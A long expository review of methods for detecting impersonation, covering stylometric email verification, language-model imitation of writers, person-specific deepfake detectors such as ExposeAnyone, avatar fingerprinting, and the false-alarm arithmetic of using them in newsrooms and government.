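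*COMPA* (Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, 2013) modelled seven of social network users' habits: when they post, which application they use, their language, their topics, the websites they link to, the people they address and whether those people are nearby. The system needed at least ten earlier messages from an account. On Twitter, the application was the most useful clue, with more than twice the weight of any other, and language and topic had the least weight.

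People often depart from their habits for innocent reasons, such as trying a new app, so COMPA did not act on one odd message. It raised an alarm only when at least ten similar messages appeared within an hour and enough of them were out of character for the accounts that sent them (more than three-quarters in a group of ten). The researchers ran it on 1.4 billion tweets from three months of 2011. When it grouped messages by their text, it flagged 343,229 accounts, and 3.6 per cent of those alarms were false. This figure does not measure the share of innocent users who were flagged.

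This rule works against mass fraud but misses a single forged message from one account. A follow-up, *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks*, dropped the need for a group for high-profile accounts, because they often behave very consistently. The system would have caught three real takeovers of accounts belonging to companies and news agencies. It also correctly found nothing wrong when an American restaurant chain faked a hack of its own account. These four incidents are too few to give an error rate.

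In *That Ain't You*, Stringhini and Thonnard (2014) describe IdentityMailer, a system that checks whether a single email was written by its apparent sender. It combined more than 500 measurements of writing style with the time of sending, the layout, the links and the recipients. It learned each user's habits by comparing their emails with other people's, so habits shared across the office counted for little. They tested it on 148 users from the Enron collection, a set of emails made public during the investigation into the energy company's collapse.

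| Emails the user had already sent | Genuine emails rejected, all habits | Genuine emails rejected, style alone | Other people's emails caught, all habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% | 22% | 90% |
| 8,000 | 2% | 10% | 96% |

Checking timing, contacts and layout as well cut false rejections by almost two-thirds for users with 1,000 sent emails, and by more for those with 8,000. But at the 8 per cent rate, someone who sends 33 emails a day, the corporate average that Stringhini and Thonnard cite, would still face nearly three false rejections a day. They limited the disruption by checking each email before it was sent. The sender of a suspicious email would have to enter a code from their phone, so a false rejection would take a few seconds to clear and the message would not be lost.

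The researchers also tested the system on 546 real fraudulent emails that had got past a security company's defences, changing the sender's name to each of the 148 users in turn. The system caught about 90 per cent for users with 1,000 sent emails, but the criminals had not tried to imitate these users. The researchers then adjusted the emails' measurements to match each user's 20 most common words, busiest hour and favourite contact. On average, an extra 8.4 per cent of the emails got through. For 43 per cent of users the changes did not help the attacker, partly because colleagues often share the most common habits. The test changed only the measurements, so nobody had to write a convincing email with the right word frequencies, which a language model can attempt in seconds.

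### How closely language models imitate everyday writers

Two studies gave GPT-4o genuine Enron emails and asked it to write like the people who had sent them. In one, a verification model accepted 96 per cent of the imitations, while in the other, verification methods mostly rejected them. The subject matter of the emails probably explains the difference.

The high figure comes from *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025), which tested six models on 400 everyday writers. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, and had to write that text in the person's style. The verifier then compared the imitation with the original. It was right 88 to 91 per cent of the time on genuine texts. The table shows how many imitations the verifier accepted, with the range across models. The researchers ran only four of the six models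 without samples.

| Genre | Accepted, five samples | Accepted, no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Forum posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The verifier accepted at least 85 per cent of emails from models that had never seen the person's writing and so could not imitate its style. These emails covered the same subject as the originals, and the verifier had probably learned to treat a shared subject as a sign of shared authorship. Giving the models samples of that writing raised the acceptance rate by only about 11 percentage points. Blogs were much harder to imitate even when the content was supplied, perhaps because informal writing leaves more room for personal habits. Using ten samples instead of two made little difference.

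Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite a text by an unrelated person in the style of each target, so that the content had no connection with the target. They tested emails, text messages and tweets, with instructions ranging from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and voted on them. They then used six verification methods to calculate likelihood ratios, which express how much more probable the measured similarity is if the target wrote the text than if someone else did.

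The great majority of results indicated that someone other than the person being imitated had written the text. This evidence was strongest for tweets and weakest for emails, and one of the six methods, AdHominem, often gave inconclusive results. The elaborate instructions produced no better imitations than the single-sentence instruction. However, every imitation in a genre was a rewrite of the same source text, so one unusual text could have affected all the results for that genre.

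Some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more often than they rejected genuine writing by other people. For emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69 per cent higher for the imitations. Since no rate can exceed 100 per cent, LUAR can have rejected at most 59 per cent of other people's genuine emails, which would make it a poor defence against a human forger. It seems to have been responding partly to signs of AI writing. Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary and repeated itself less than the people it imitated, and they suggest that LUAR may have been detecting AI text, though nobody intended it to. Phoneme profiles may likewise be detecting synthetic speech when they reject cloned voices.

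Gupta and Ishihara tested six newer models in December 2025 and January 2026. For each of 100 reviewers, they gave every model three of the person's Amazon reviews, about 2,100 words in all, and asked it to write a review of 600 to 900 words about a different kind of product. They used both a simple and a more detailed prompt. LUAR accepted 32.5 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's imitations as the reviewer's own writing, 2.5 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's and 1.5 per cent of Grok 4.1 Fast's. It accepted none from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro or DeepSeek 3.2.

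Gemini did well mainly by copying. With the simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the samples, compared with 58 between different reviews by the same people. The detailed prompt told it not to copy, but its reviews still contained 690 matches. In one case it reused a reviewer's complaint about buying a Proctor-Silex, changing only the brand name to "off-brand torture device". A forger has no reason to care whether an imitation succeeds by skill or by copying, but a defender who has the person's earlier messages could expose this kind of forgery by searching them for repeated sentences.

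The 100 reviewers were the most consistent writers in the collection, and among them, the models generally imitated the most consistent most closely. Reviewers with unusual styles were not reliably easier or harder to imitate. A consistent style therefore makes someone easier to verify but also easier to imitate. Because the reviewers were selected for consistency, all their genuine reviews fell within the threshold, so the experiment cannot measure how often the test would reject genuine writing.

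These studies used simple prompts. Gupta and Ishihara cite 2025 work by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks using open models achieved impersonation rates of up to 78 per cent. Low success rates for casual forgers are therefore a poor guide to what a determined forger could do. Recipients also rarely run statistical tests, so an imitation that would fail every test may still fool them.

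### Public figures and stolen mailboxes

A forger who imitates a well-known author can use far more than five samples. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of individual authors. Twenty-eight readers with graduate training in creative writing compared its passages with imitations by expert human writers, without knowing which was which. They preferred the fine-tuned model's passages for fidelity to the author's style (odds ratio 8.2, where 1 means no preference). They had not favoured AI imitations produced by prompting alone.

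Fine-tuning also removed recognisable AI habits such as frequent clichés. If verification methods reject prompted imitations partly because of these habits, fine-tuned imitations could be harder to reject. The readers' preferences don't show whether this is so, since people and verification methods may rely on different features of the text.

Everyday writers publish much less, but an attacker who breaks into a mailbox may find thousands of sent emails. That could be enough for fine-tuning, which the studies of everyday writers did not test. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an AI impersonator that instead searches a database of the person's old messages and adds the relevant ones to its prompt during a live chat. This should help with facts and shared references, but it may not improve the style. When Wang and colleagues chose samples on the same subject as the email they wanted the model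 to write, the share of imitations that the verifier accepted fell from 95 to 81 per cent, possibly because the samples showed less of the person's range.

### Messages too short to judge

Most of these experiments used several hundred words at a time. Zeng and Nini, for instance, combined many tweets into one questioned text of about 500 tokens (words or parts of words). Business emails are often far shorter. Half of the Enron emails in Stringhini and Thonnard's study had fewer than 100 words, and 78 per cent had fewer than the 250 or so that earlier research had found necessary for reliable authorship tests.

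The Delta example shows why length matters. The average writer uses "but" five times per 1,000 words, so a 100-word email will often contain it once or not at all. One "but" gives a rate of 10 per 1,000 and a z-score of 2.5, while none gives a rate of zero and a z-score of −2.5. That one word moves the score by five standard deviations, although it reveals almost nothing about the author. Including hundreds of different words in the formula doesn't solve this, because most of them will not appear in the email.

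Learned methods also do worse on short texts. In *AuthBench* (2026), a large multilingual test, the best equal error rate was 10.4 per cent for short documents, 7.8 for medium, 6.0 for long and 4.8 for extra-long. Results also depend on how much known writing the analyst has. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) reported near-perfect results only when the analyst had at least 3,500 tokens of it.

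Combining several messages makes it easier to tell whether the named person wrote them. *GerAV* (2026), a study of German texts, found that accuracy was 9 points higher for pooled Reddit messages than for single ones. A company could pool messages to check whether someone has been impersonating an employee for weeks. Pooling doesn't help against a two-line request to change a supplier's bank details, because the first message may be the only one.

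A general detector for AI text does not avoid the problem. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that the human texts a detector wrongly flagged as AI averaged 221 words, while those it correctly passed averaged 421. The most common length among the wrongly flagged texts was 34 words.

### When the real author used an assistant

Verification assumes that people write their own messages, and most of the test material dates from a time when they did. The Enron emails were written before the company's collapse in 2001, and the tweets Zeng and Nini used are from 2014. Error rates from such collections apply to unaided writing, but many people now ask an AI to draft or polish their emails.

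Malik and Awan had a language model rewrite 80 genuine emails by 20 Enron employees for clarity and professionalism. LUAR attributed 71 per cent of the originals to the right employee, but only 19 per cent of the rewritten versions. Guessing would give 5 per cent. For 200 blog posts by 50 people, accuracy fell from 82 to 15 per cent. Their main rewriting model was very small, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash had a similar effect. They tested attribution rather than verification, but a verifier that uses the same embedding would presumably reject many of the rewritten emails too.

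Correcting spelling and grammar with a conventional tool lowered accuracy on the blogs by 15 points, while rewriting by a language model lowered it by 67. Telling the assistant to preserve the author's voice did not restore most of what LUAR relied on. Pooling several posts by the same blogger did not make up for the loss either. With eight original posts, LUAR identified all 20 bloggers, but with rewritten posts it levelled off at about half.

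People who edit an AI draft do not fully restore their own style. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. The edits moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but the results remained closer to AI text, and even to other participants' edited drafts, than to the person's unaided writing. Participants often felt that the edited text represented them well, so a genuine sender may not realise that an email no longer matches their earlier ones.

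An AI-text detector often cannot explain a mismatch. The next table shows the results a detector and a verifier would typically give for a long message.

| Who produced the message | AI-text detector | Authorship verification |
|---|---|---|
| The protected person, unaided | No AI | Match |
| The protected person, with heavy AI help | Possibly AI | Probable mismatch |
| A forger, unaided | No AI | Mismatch |
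| A forger, with AI | Possibly AI | Probable mismatch |

An honest email that an assistant rewrote and a forgery that an AI wrote can give the same results on both tests, so the tests may not separate them. The AI detector's result is also uncertain. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared text from eight language models with human writing in five domains. Text that the models wrote from scratch consistently stood out for its varied vocabulary and unpredictability. Human text that a model only edited lacked this pattern and was much harder to tell from unedited human writing. An assistant's edits can therefore remove the author's style from an email without leaving clear signs of AI.

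One response would be to enrol people with their AI-assisted emails as well as their unaided ones. This should reduce false rejections, but it would also help a forger with the same assistant to pass if assisted texts by different people are as similar as Baumler and colleagues found. Habits of timing and contact are more promising, because an assistant that rewrites an email does not change when the person sends it or to whom. These habits offer less protection once an attacker can learn them from the account's sent folder.

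## What happens when the forger copies the mannerisms too?

Behavioural models rely on forgery software copying how a person looks and sounds, but not the habits that appear over several seconds of talking. Norman and Farid (2025), in *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies*, call it a fundamental limitation of deepfakes that the person talking is not the person the video claims to show. If software could also learn how the protected person nods, smiles and gestures, a fake would no longer have to show the habits of the person talking.

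Boháček and Farid considered this possibility in 2022 and judged a direct counterattack "(currently) unlikely" because forgery software did not model the patterns their detector measured, such as the link between Zelenskyy's head and hand movements. The software also generated only one or a few frames at a time, so it could not maintain a pattern across the ten seconds the detector examined.

### What has changed since 2022

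The second reason no longer holds. The tests of *ExposeAnyone* include eight-second videos (about 200 frames) from the generator Sora 2. *Beyond Monologue* (2026), a paper on avatars that both talk and listen, cites a system that makes "infinite-length" avatar video from a soundtrack. An avatar in a longer video won't necessarily move like a particular person, but the software now has enough time to maintain a habit.

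The first reason is weaker too. In *Avatar Fingerprinting for Authorized Use of Synthetic Talking-Head Videos*, Prashnani, Nagano and colleagues mention generators trained on a single person and others that try to preserve a person's style, but set both aside because training a model for each person is hard to do at scale. That hardly hinders a forger with one target, especially if the target is a president with hours of speeches online. The footage that makes a behavioural model possible can also train a generator. *MANGO* (2026), on 3D talking heads, cites one "speaker-specific" generator and another that produces facial animation and head movement in a chosen style.

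There is much less evidence on how faithfully such systems reproduce one person's movements. Most studies examine reenactment, in which the software follows a recording of a driver, and even then it loses detail. Pedrouzo-Rodriguez, Delgado-DeRobles and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Really You?*, show an avatar that frowns less than its driver and does not follow the mouth precisely. In an example from Prashnani and colleagues, the driver squints but the avatar's eyes are shut. Inventing new movements that are typical of someone should be harder than copying a recording. The Sora 2 videos in *ExposeAnyone* are the closest to a direct test of this.

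### How ExposeAnyone works

ExposeAnyone begins with a model that predicts a speaker's facial expressions from their voice. The researchers trained it on 200,359 clips (445 hours) without labelling who was speaking. Software represents each frame with 53 numbers, 50 for the expression and three for the position of the jaw, and leaves out the shape of the face.

Software that fits each frame separately easily confuses face shape with expression, as the MOTIF results suggested. ExposeAnyone therefore fits a single face shape to the whole clip and then refines the expressions. On one collection, this step raised its AUC from 46.8 per cent, no better than guessing, to 93.5 per cent.

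The predictor is a diffusion model. During training, the software adds random noise to a real sequence of expressions, and the model learns to predict that noise from the noisy sequence and the speech audio. To do this well, it has to learn which facial movements usually accompany which sounds.

To enrol someone, the researchers add an adapter, a small set of extra values that adjusts the model to that person while the rest of the model stays fixed. Training an adapter on eight videos takes less than 15 minutes on one powerful graphics processor.

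To test a video, the software adds noise to its expressions and has the model predict the noise twice, once with the adapter and once without. The score is the ratio of the two errors:

A = E‖ε − ε̂ₚ‖² / E‖ε − ε̂₀‖²

Here ε is the noise the software added, ε̂ₚ is the prediction with the person's adapter, and ε̂₀ is the prediction without it. E is an average over 60 noise levels, with 64 random samples at each. The researchers leave out the lightest and heaviest noise because the adapter makes little difference when the prediction is too easy or too hard. If the speaker moves like the protected person, the adapter should reduce the error and give a score below 1.

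Dividing the errors corrects for how hard a video is to predict. In an invented example, the model tests three videos:

| Video | Error with adapter | Error without adapter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, calm speech | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Genuine, animated speech | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Fake, calm speech | 0.21 | 0.20 | 1.05 |

The fake has a much smaller error with the adapter than the animated genuine speech because calm faces are easier to predict. Only the ratio distinguishes the fake. The researchers found the same with real data, where neither error alone separated real videos from fakes.

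### Accuracy and compression

The next table gives the AUC on four collections for ExposeAnyone, the best other system on each, and POI-Forensics, which also uses reference videos.

| Collection | ExposeAnyone | Best other system | POI-Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-TIMIT | 99.72 | 99.91 (FTCN) | 85.65 |
| DFDCP | 93.45 | 93.98 (ForensicsAdapter) | 85.34 |
| KoDF | 95.31 | 97.40 (DFD-FCG) | 64.91 |
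| IDForge | 92.40 | 95.79 (AltFreezing) | 72.60 |
| Average | 95.22 | 91.00 (DFD-FCG) | 77.13 |

ExposeAnyone has the highest average, although it does not come first on any collection. Each general detector that beats it on one collection does worse than it on another. DFD-FCG, for instance, falls to 77.56 per cent on IDForge. A newsroom that cannot know which software made a suspicious video would have good reason to prefer the more consistent system.

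Results on compressed videos strengthen that case. AltFreezing was slightly better than ExposeAnyone on undamaged IDForge videos, but its AUC fell by 36.7 points under severe compression, while ExposeAnyone's fell by 2.0.

To classify a video as genuine or fake from its score, the researchers measured the average and standard deviation of scores for eight genuine videos of each person. On KoDF, a threshold two standard deviations above the average classified 90.9 per cent of videos correctly. But testing an eight-second video takes about 46 seconds on the same kind of processor, which is too slow for a live call.

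### The Sora 2 test

Sora 2's Cameo feature generates video of a specific person. The researchers used the public Cameos of the YouTuber iJustine, the investor Mark Cuban and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They enrolled each person with 40 clips from four real videos and took 12 test clips from four others. They then asked Sora 2 for 12 fakes of each person with similar scenes and the same words, though it refused a few of these requests. The table shows the AUC for several detectors.

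| Detector | iJustine | Cuban | Altman | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExposeAnyone | 98.61 | 84.72 | 100.00 | 94.44 |
| ID-Reveal | 83.33 | 87.50 | 75.69 | 81.02 |
| B-Free (general) | 65.97 | 71.53 | 76.39 | 71.30 |
| POI-Forensics | 41.67 | 43.75 | 72.22 | 52.55 |
| AltFreezing (general) | 27.78 | 38.19 | 15.97 | 27.31 |

AltFreezing usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real videos. ExposeAnyone did far better on average, which suggests that Sora 2 did not fully reproduce how these people move their faces when they talk. The result for Cuban is less reassuring, because ExposeAnyone wrongly ranked about 22 of the 144 possible pairings of a real clip with a fake (12 of each).

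The test is also too small to give a reliable error rate, and the high scores may not come entirely from movement. When ExposeAnyone analyses a questioned video, it uses the face shape that it measured in the protected person's first reference video. If Sora 2 drew Altman's jaw slightly too wide, the error would end up in the expression numbers and could raise the score even if the movement were right. Researchers could check this by using Altman's own movements to animate a synthetic likeness of him. If that video also scored high, the face shape would be at least part of the cause.

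The fakes date from 2025, and the test used only one generator. A newer generator, or one trained on hours of a politician's speeches, might copy the mannerisms more closely.

### A detector that can also generate

The model that tests someone's expressions can also produce them. A diffusion model generates a sequence by starting with pure noise and removing a little of the noise it predicts at each step, until the result is plausible. With the adapter switched on, ExposeAnyone's model could in principle turn any soundtrack into expressions typical of the protected person. Anyone who obtains the model and the adapter has part of what they need to imitate that person.

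The model is only part of what a forger would need. The 53 numbers do not cover head or arm movements, and a forger would need other software to turn them into a picture. The researchers did not test how convincing the generated expressions would be, but they did find that generation and detection need different settings. Strengthening the influence of the adapter and the speech usually helps a generator, but it made detection worse.

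A forger cannot reuse the Obama model so directly, because it scores a list of correlations and cannot produce a face. But the forger could still use its score to judge which of two attempts was closer to the real Obama.

### Forgeries that need no imitation

A forger can also use a lip-sync fake, which keeps most of the protected person's real behaviour. MOTIF had trouble with some of these fakes. ExposeAnyone can examine the altered mouth and jaw, but it reports no separate figure for lip-sync fakes.

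A behavioural model has even less to detect in replayed footage, such as that used in the false Klitschko calls. Fraudsters also use real footage against identity checks, according to Biometric Update's *Persona sees ‘fraud slop’ pale next to simple presentation attacks*. Persona, a company that sells such checks, analysed just over 27 million fraudulent selfies from the first half of 2026. In the more complex injection attacks, where the fraudster feeds a video into the system in place of the camera's picture, videos of real people were more common than AI-generated selfies. These figures are for selfie checks, not speeches or meetings, but a behavioural model would also be vulnerable to real footage.

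Improving the behavioural model will not solve this. A better defence is to look for the original recording, as Daniel Laufer did with the Klitschko interview, or to ask a live caller to do something that old footage is unlikely to contain.

### The case for secrecy

If anyone can run a detector, forgers can use it to discard attempts that fail, and developers can train a generator to produce movements that score well. Published accuracy figures rarely account for this. *Beyond the Voice* (2025), which describes a system that verifies speakers by their jaw movements, notes that the standard test of a biometric system is a "zero-effort" attack. In such a test, researchers compare the target's profile with samples from people who were not trying to imitate the target. The comedians in the Obama study did try to imitate him, but they had no score to practise against.

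Boháček and Farid therefore did not release their trained model to the public. They offered it to reputable news organisations and to government agencies working against disinformation, and said researchers in digital forensics could ask for it. They expected this to slow counterattacks but not prevent them.

However, secrecy makes errors harder to find. Outsiders can spot the overlap between training and test clips in the Zelenskyy study from its published description, but they need the model itself to find out how often it rejects new speeches. Pedrouzo-Rodriguez and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to reproduce NVIDIA's work on avatars, described below, because the code was not public and most research groups could not afford the computing power to retrain the system. A later paper, *Leveraging Avatar Fingerprinting* (Pedrouzo-Rodriguez, Gomez and colleagues, 2026),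 adds that such restrictions make it hard to know whether a system recognises a person's movements or quirks of the software that made the test videos.

Keeping the model secret also protects less as enrolment gets easier. When building a model took hours of video and considerable expertise, withholding it could add weeks to a forger's work. With a published method that enrols someone from eight short videos, a forger can build a substitute from public footage in minutes. Fakes tuned to pass the substitute might often pass the defender's model too, even though the two would not be identical.

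A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and test data but keep the protected person's template private. Independent testers could examine the actual model under an agreement not to release it. If the public can submit videos for checking, the service should return only a verdict and limit attempts, because detailed scores would give forgers much of the help they would get from the template.

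### When the wrong person drives an authorised avatar

Some synthetic video is legitimate. A company may let an employee attend meetings as a photorealistic avatar, and some video-call systems save bandwidth by sending a description of the speaker's movements and rebuilding the face at the other end. A general detector can't identify an impostor in these cases, because the video is synthetic whoever controls it.

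Prashnani and colleagues at NVIDIA use the term "avatar fingerprinting" for checking who is driving a synthetic video. They recorded 46 people talking in pairs on video calls and added recordings of 115 actors from two older collections. They used three generators to make 654,726 synthetic videos in which people drove either their own likeness or somebody else's.

Their system locates 126 points on the face in each frame and measures the distance between every pair, which gives 126 × 125 / 2 = 7,875 distances. A network turns 71 frames of these distances, a little under three seconds of video, into one embedding. For each training clip, the researchers calculate:

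p = N / (N + Q + R)

N measures the clip's similarity to other videos by the same driver, whatever face they show. Q measures its similarity to videos of the same face with a different driver, and R measures its similarity to the driver's own clips with the frames in random order. Training minimises −log p, which raises N and lowers Q and R. Recognising the face therefore doesn't help the network, and including R makes the network less likely to rely on a single typical expression.

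The average AUC was 85 per cent on 35 people who had not appeared in training, and about 83 per cent when the test videos came from a generator not used in training. On the same task, the method behind the Obama model scored between 67 and 73 per cent. NVIDIA's system did worse with people who showed little emotion, and when the generator failed to carry over the expressions that distinguished the driver.

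Later tests with newer generators are less encouraging. In 2025, Pedrouzo-Rodriguez and colleagues built a smaller system for detecting stolen avatars, and its AUC approached 80 per cent. In a 2026 benchmark covering three recent generators, they found that avatars retain traces of the identity of the person controlling them, but that existing systems are highly sensitive to a change of generator or source collection.

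Ogata, Yoshiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Unveil the Mask*, measured how large the effect can be. They entered a competition in which systems had to decide whether two avatar videos had the same driver. The table shows the AUC of their final system, by whether the driver in each video was speaking or listening.

| Videos compared | Generators seen in training | Unseen generators |
|---|---|---|
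| Speaking and speaking | 94.6 | 71.1 |
| Speaking and listening | 84.5 | 57.3 |
| Listening and speaking | 88.1 | 58.7 |
| Listening and listening | 92.8 | 67.8 |
| Average | 90.1 | 63.7 |

On unseen generators, the system was only modestly better than guessing. Even those figures are generous, because Ogata and colleagues used different models for the two halves of the test, and in practice a defender may not know whether the generator is a familiar one.

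The competition also casts doubt on an earlier result. The method of Chapariniya and colleagues, which subtracts neighbouring frames to remove the face's appearance, was one of the baselines and scored 84.4 per cent on familiar generators but 52.0 per cent on unseen ones. Ogata and colleagues trained similar models and found that the embeddings contained almost no information about whose face the avatar showed, so the subtraction worked as intended. They concluded that the models had partly learned how particular generators render movement. A detector trained to recognise drivers through one generator may therefore fail with another.

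*Unmasking Puppeteers* (Samadi Vahdati, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to protect low-bandwidth video calls without enrolling anyone. In these calls, the sender's system transmits a portrait at the start, then only a short numerical code for each frame, describing the pose and expression. An impostor can send somebody else's portrait and animate it with their own movements. But the code also contains traces of the sender's own anatomy, such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the jaw. The defence compares these traces with the portrait.

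The detector's average AUC was about 97 per cent across five generators, and 92.5 per cent when the researchers trained it on one collection and tested it on two others. In the same tests, seven general detectors averaged between about 50 and 67 per cent. The person-specific detector needs about 1.3 seconds of video and runs in real time.

This defence does not measure mannerisms, so an impostor who had perfectly learned the owner's habits should still fail the test. But it needs access to the transmitted code, which a recorded video does not contain. It also depends on a flaw in the call software, which does not completely separate expression from anatomy. If developers fixed that flaw, the traces it detects would disappear.

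*Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) extends the idea to cloned voices, which may have the delivery of the person who was cloned or of someone else.

### Is it harder to match everything at once?

Boháček and Farid's main reply is that a forger has to match the face, the gestures, the voice and how all three are coordinated, so copying Zelenskyy's smile is not enough if it appears at the wrong point in a gesture.

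Their Zelenskyy results give this some support, despite the overlap between training and test clips. A model that combined face and arm movements caught nearly all the lip-sync fakes, although models using either alone caught few. But the company that made those fakes had changed the mouth and voice without trying to match them to the gestures. The results show that a combined model can catch a forger who ignores the links between face and gesture, but not how hard those links are to copy.

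In the avatar competition, Ogata and colleagues combined a model that follows points on the face with one that examines the picture. On familiar generators, three versions of the facial-point model together had an AUC of 77.8 per cent and the picture model had 83.1, while the combination reached 84.4. On unseen generators, the combination scored 59.6 per cent, below the 61.1 that the facial points achieved alone. Adding a second source of evidence helps only if it is still informative about the fakes being tested.

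Separate tests also reject more genuine videos. Suppose a forger has a 30 per cent chance of passing each of three independent tests. The chance of passing all three is 2.7 per cent, but if each test wrongly rejects 5 per cent of genuine videos, requiring all three would reject about 14 per cent of them. Boháček and Farid avoid this by feeding all the correlations into one model with one threshold.

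The argument for checking several channels is strongest when a forger uses separate programs for the voice, face and body, because nothing then coordinates them. A generator that produces sound and picture together can learn how the two are related, even in one particular person if it has enough footage. ExposeAnyone already tests part of that relationship by checking whether the expressions suit the speech. On its four main collections, removing the sound lowered the average AUC only from 95.2 to 93.7 per cent. Most of its accuracy therefore came from the face alone, which a forger would probably try to copy first.

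## What does a mismatch prove in practice?

Even a fairly accurate behavioural model can raise mostly false alarms. Genuine recordings usually far outnumber fakes, so if the model wrongly rejects even a small share of the genuine ones, those mistakes may outnumber the fakes it catches.

### How many alarms are correct?

The Obama model shows how large this effect can be. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, the threshold that let through 1 per cent of lip-sync segments let through 70 per cent of genuine ones. If a newsroom used that threshold to check 1,000 genuine segments and 10 lip-sync fakes, the model would flag about 300 genuine segments and probably all 10 fakes, so only about 3 per cent of the flagged segments would be fake.

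The model does better on face-swaps. At the threshold that lets 1 per cent of them pass, it recognised 96 per cent of genuine segments. With 10 face-swaps instead of lip-sync fakes, the newsroom would get about 40 false alarms and 10 correct ones, so about 20 per cent of the flagged segments would be fake. But a newsroom rarely knows in advance which kind of fake to expect. If it wants to catch nearly all lip-sync fakes, it has to accept the 300 false alarms.

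Relaxing the threshold helps only a little. If the newsroom lets through one in ten lip-sync fakes, the model recognises 88 per cent of genuine segments. It then flags 120 genuine segments and 9 fakes, so 7 per cent of its alarms are correct.

The newsroom would gain much more by checking only videos it already has reason to doubt. The effect of an alarm follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of a fake after an alarm = odds before × (share of fakes flagged / share of genuine recordings flagged)

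At the lip-sync threshold, the fraction is 0.99 / 0.30, or 3.3. If half of the doubtful videos are fakes, the odds that a video is fake are 1 to 1 before the test and 3.3 to 1 after an alarm, a probability of 77 per cent. At the face-swap threshold, the fraction is 0.99 / 0.04, or about 25. The table shows the probability that a video is fake, before and after the test.

| Before the test | Flagged, lip-sync threshold | Flagged, face-swap threshold | Passed, lip-sync threshold |
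|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 20% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 27% | 73% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 77% | 96% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.6% | 11% |

Because the lip-sync threshold is strict, a pass is much stronger evidence that a segment is genuine than an alarm is that it is fake. A genuine segment is 70 times as likely as a lip-sync fake to pass, while a fake is only 3.3 times as likely as a genuine segment to raise an alarm.

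These numbers are less certain than they look. The 1 per cent of lip-sync segments that passed was a single segment out of 111, and the test included even fewer face-swaps. The formula also assumes that the newsroom's suspicion and the model's alarm are separate pieces of evidence. If an editor doubts a video because the speaker's head is oddly still, and the model's alarm comes from the same stillness, the alarm adds less evidence than the table shows.

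### Mismatches with innocent causes

The calculation also assumes that the person still behaves as they did when the analysts set the threshold. Illness, ageing or a new setting can lower the scores of genuine recordings. In an invented example, a politician's genuine recordings have an average score of 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and the scores follow a bell curve, so a threshold of 64 rejects about 5 per cent of them. If an illness lowers the average to 65, the same threshold rejects 46 per cent.

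Something like this may have happened in Gabon. President Ali Bongo had been out of public view for months when his government released a video of his New Year's address at the end of 2018. Berkman Klein Center's *Welcome to the age of uncertainty* (2019) describes an immobile right arm, mumbled passages and odd facial expressions. According to Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019), critics also noticed that he blinked only about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the average. Hany Farid, who worked on the Obama and Zelenskyy models, watched other videos of Bongo and told the magazine that the speech patterns did not match. The detection company Deeptrace did not think the video was a deepfake, though both said they could not be certain. A week after the video came out, soldiers attempted a coup and cited its oddness as proof that something was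 wrong with the president.

The vice-president had already announced that Bongo had suffered a stroke in the autumn. A stroke can weaken one arm, slur speech and change facial expressions, so Farid could have been right about the mismatch even if the video was genuine. The activist Marc Ona Essangui believed that the government was hiding the state of Bongo's health, but that the man in the video was Bongo. A model built from Bongo's speeches before the stroke would probably have flagged the address. Analysts could not easily have updated the model, because the government had released only a few pictures and one silent video since he fell ill.

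Editing can cause a mismatch too. When a glitch in a video of President Trump set off deepfake claims, Farid attributed the oddities to morph cuts, according to EBU Spotlight's *Trump video glitch triggers deepfake claims and health concerns*. A morph cut hides the join between two clips by blending one into the other, so the face may briefly move in a way the speaker's never did. Another researcher's tests on the video were inconclusive.

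A mismatch is evidence that a recording differs from the reference material, but it does not show that software made the recording. An impostor in make-up, a recent stroke and a face-swap could all produce the same score. To tell them apart, an analyst needs other evidence, such as traces of synthesis, the original file or an eyewitness account.

Researchers can partly avoid the problem of changing behaviour by choosing thresholds after seeing the results. *MOTIF*, for instance, reports balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on genuine videos and on fakes, at whichever threshold works best for each person. The paper assumes that a user would have some known examples of that person to set the threshold. A newsroom may have many old speeches but no recent fakes and no genuine footage from after an illness.

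### Government, election and newsroom use

DARPA, the US military's research agency, developed person-specific models in its Media Forensics programme (2016 to 2020) and its successor, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor). *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the models needed about an hour of genuine video of each person and could distinguish that person from impersonators and deepfakes. It calls the models a "compelling defense" for prominent people, but says that researchers still need to extend them to more camera angles and add gestures, posture and speech. Matthew Turek, a co-author, managed DARPA's work in this area, so the assessment is not independent.

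DARPA also built the models into a software tool for checking videos of people such as the President, according to GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*. The article mentions partners in defence, intelligence and law enforcement, but gives no error rates and no real case in which an agency used the tool. Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge* reports that DARPA has since hired a company, Aptima, to turn SemaFor's research into products.

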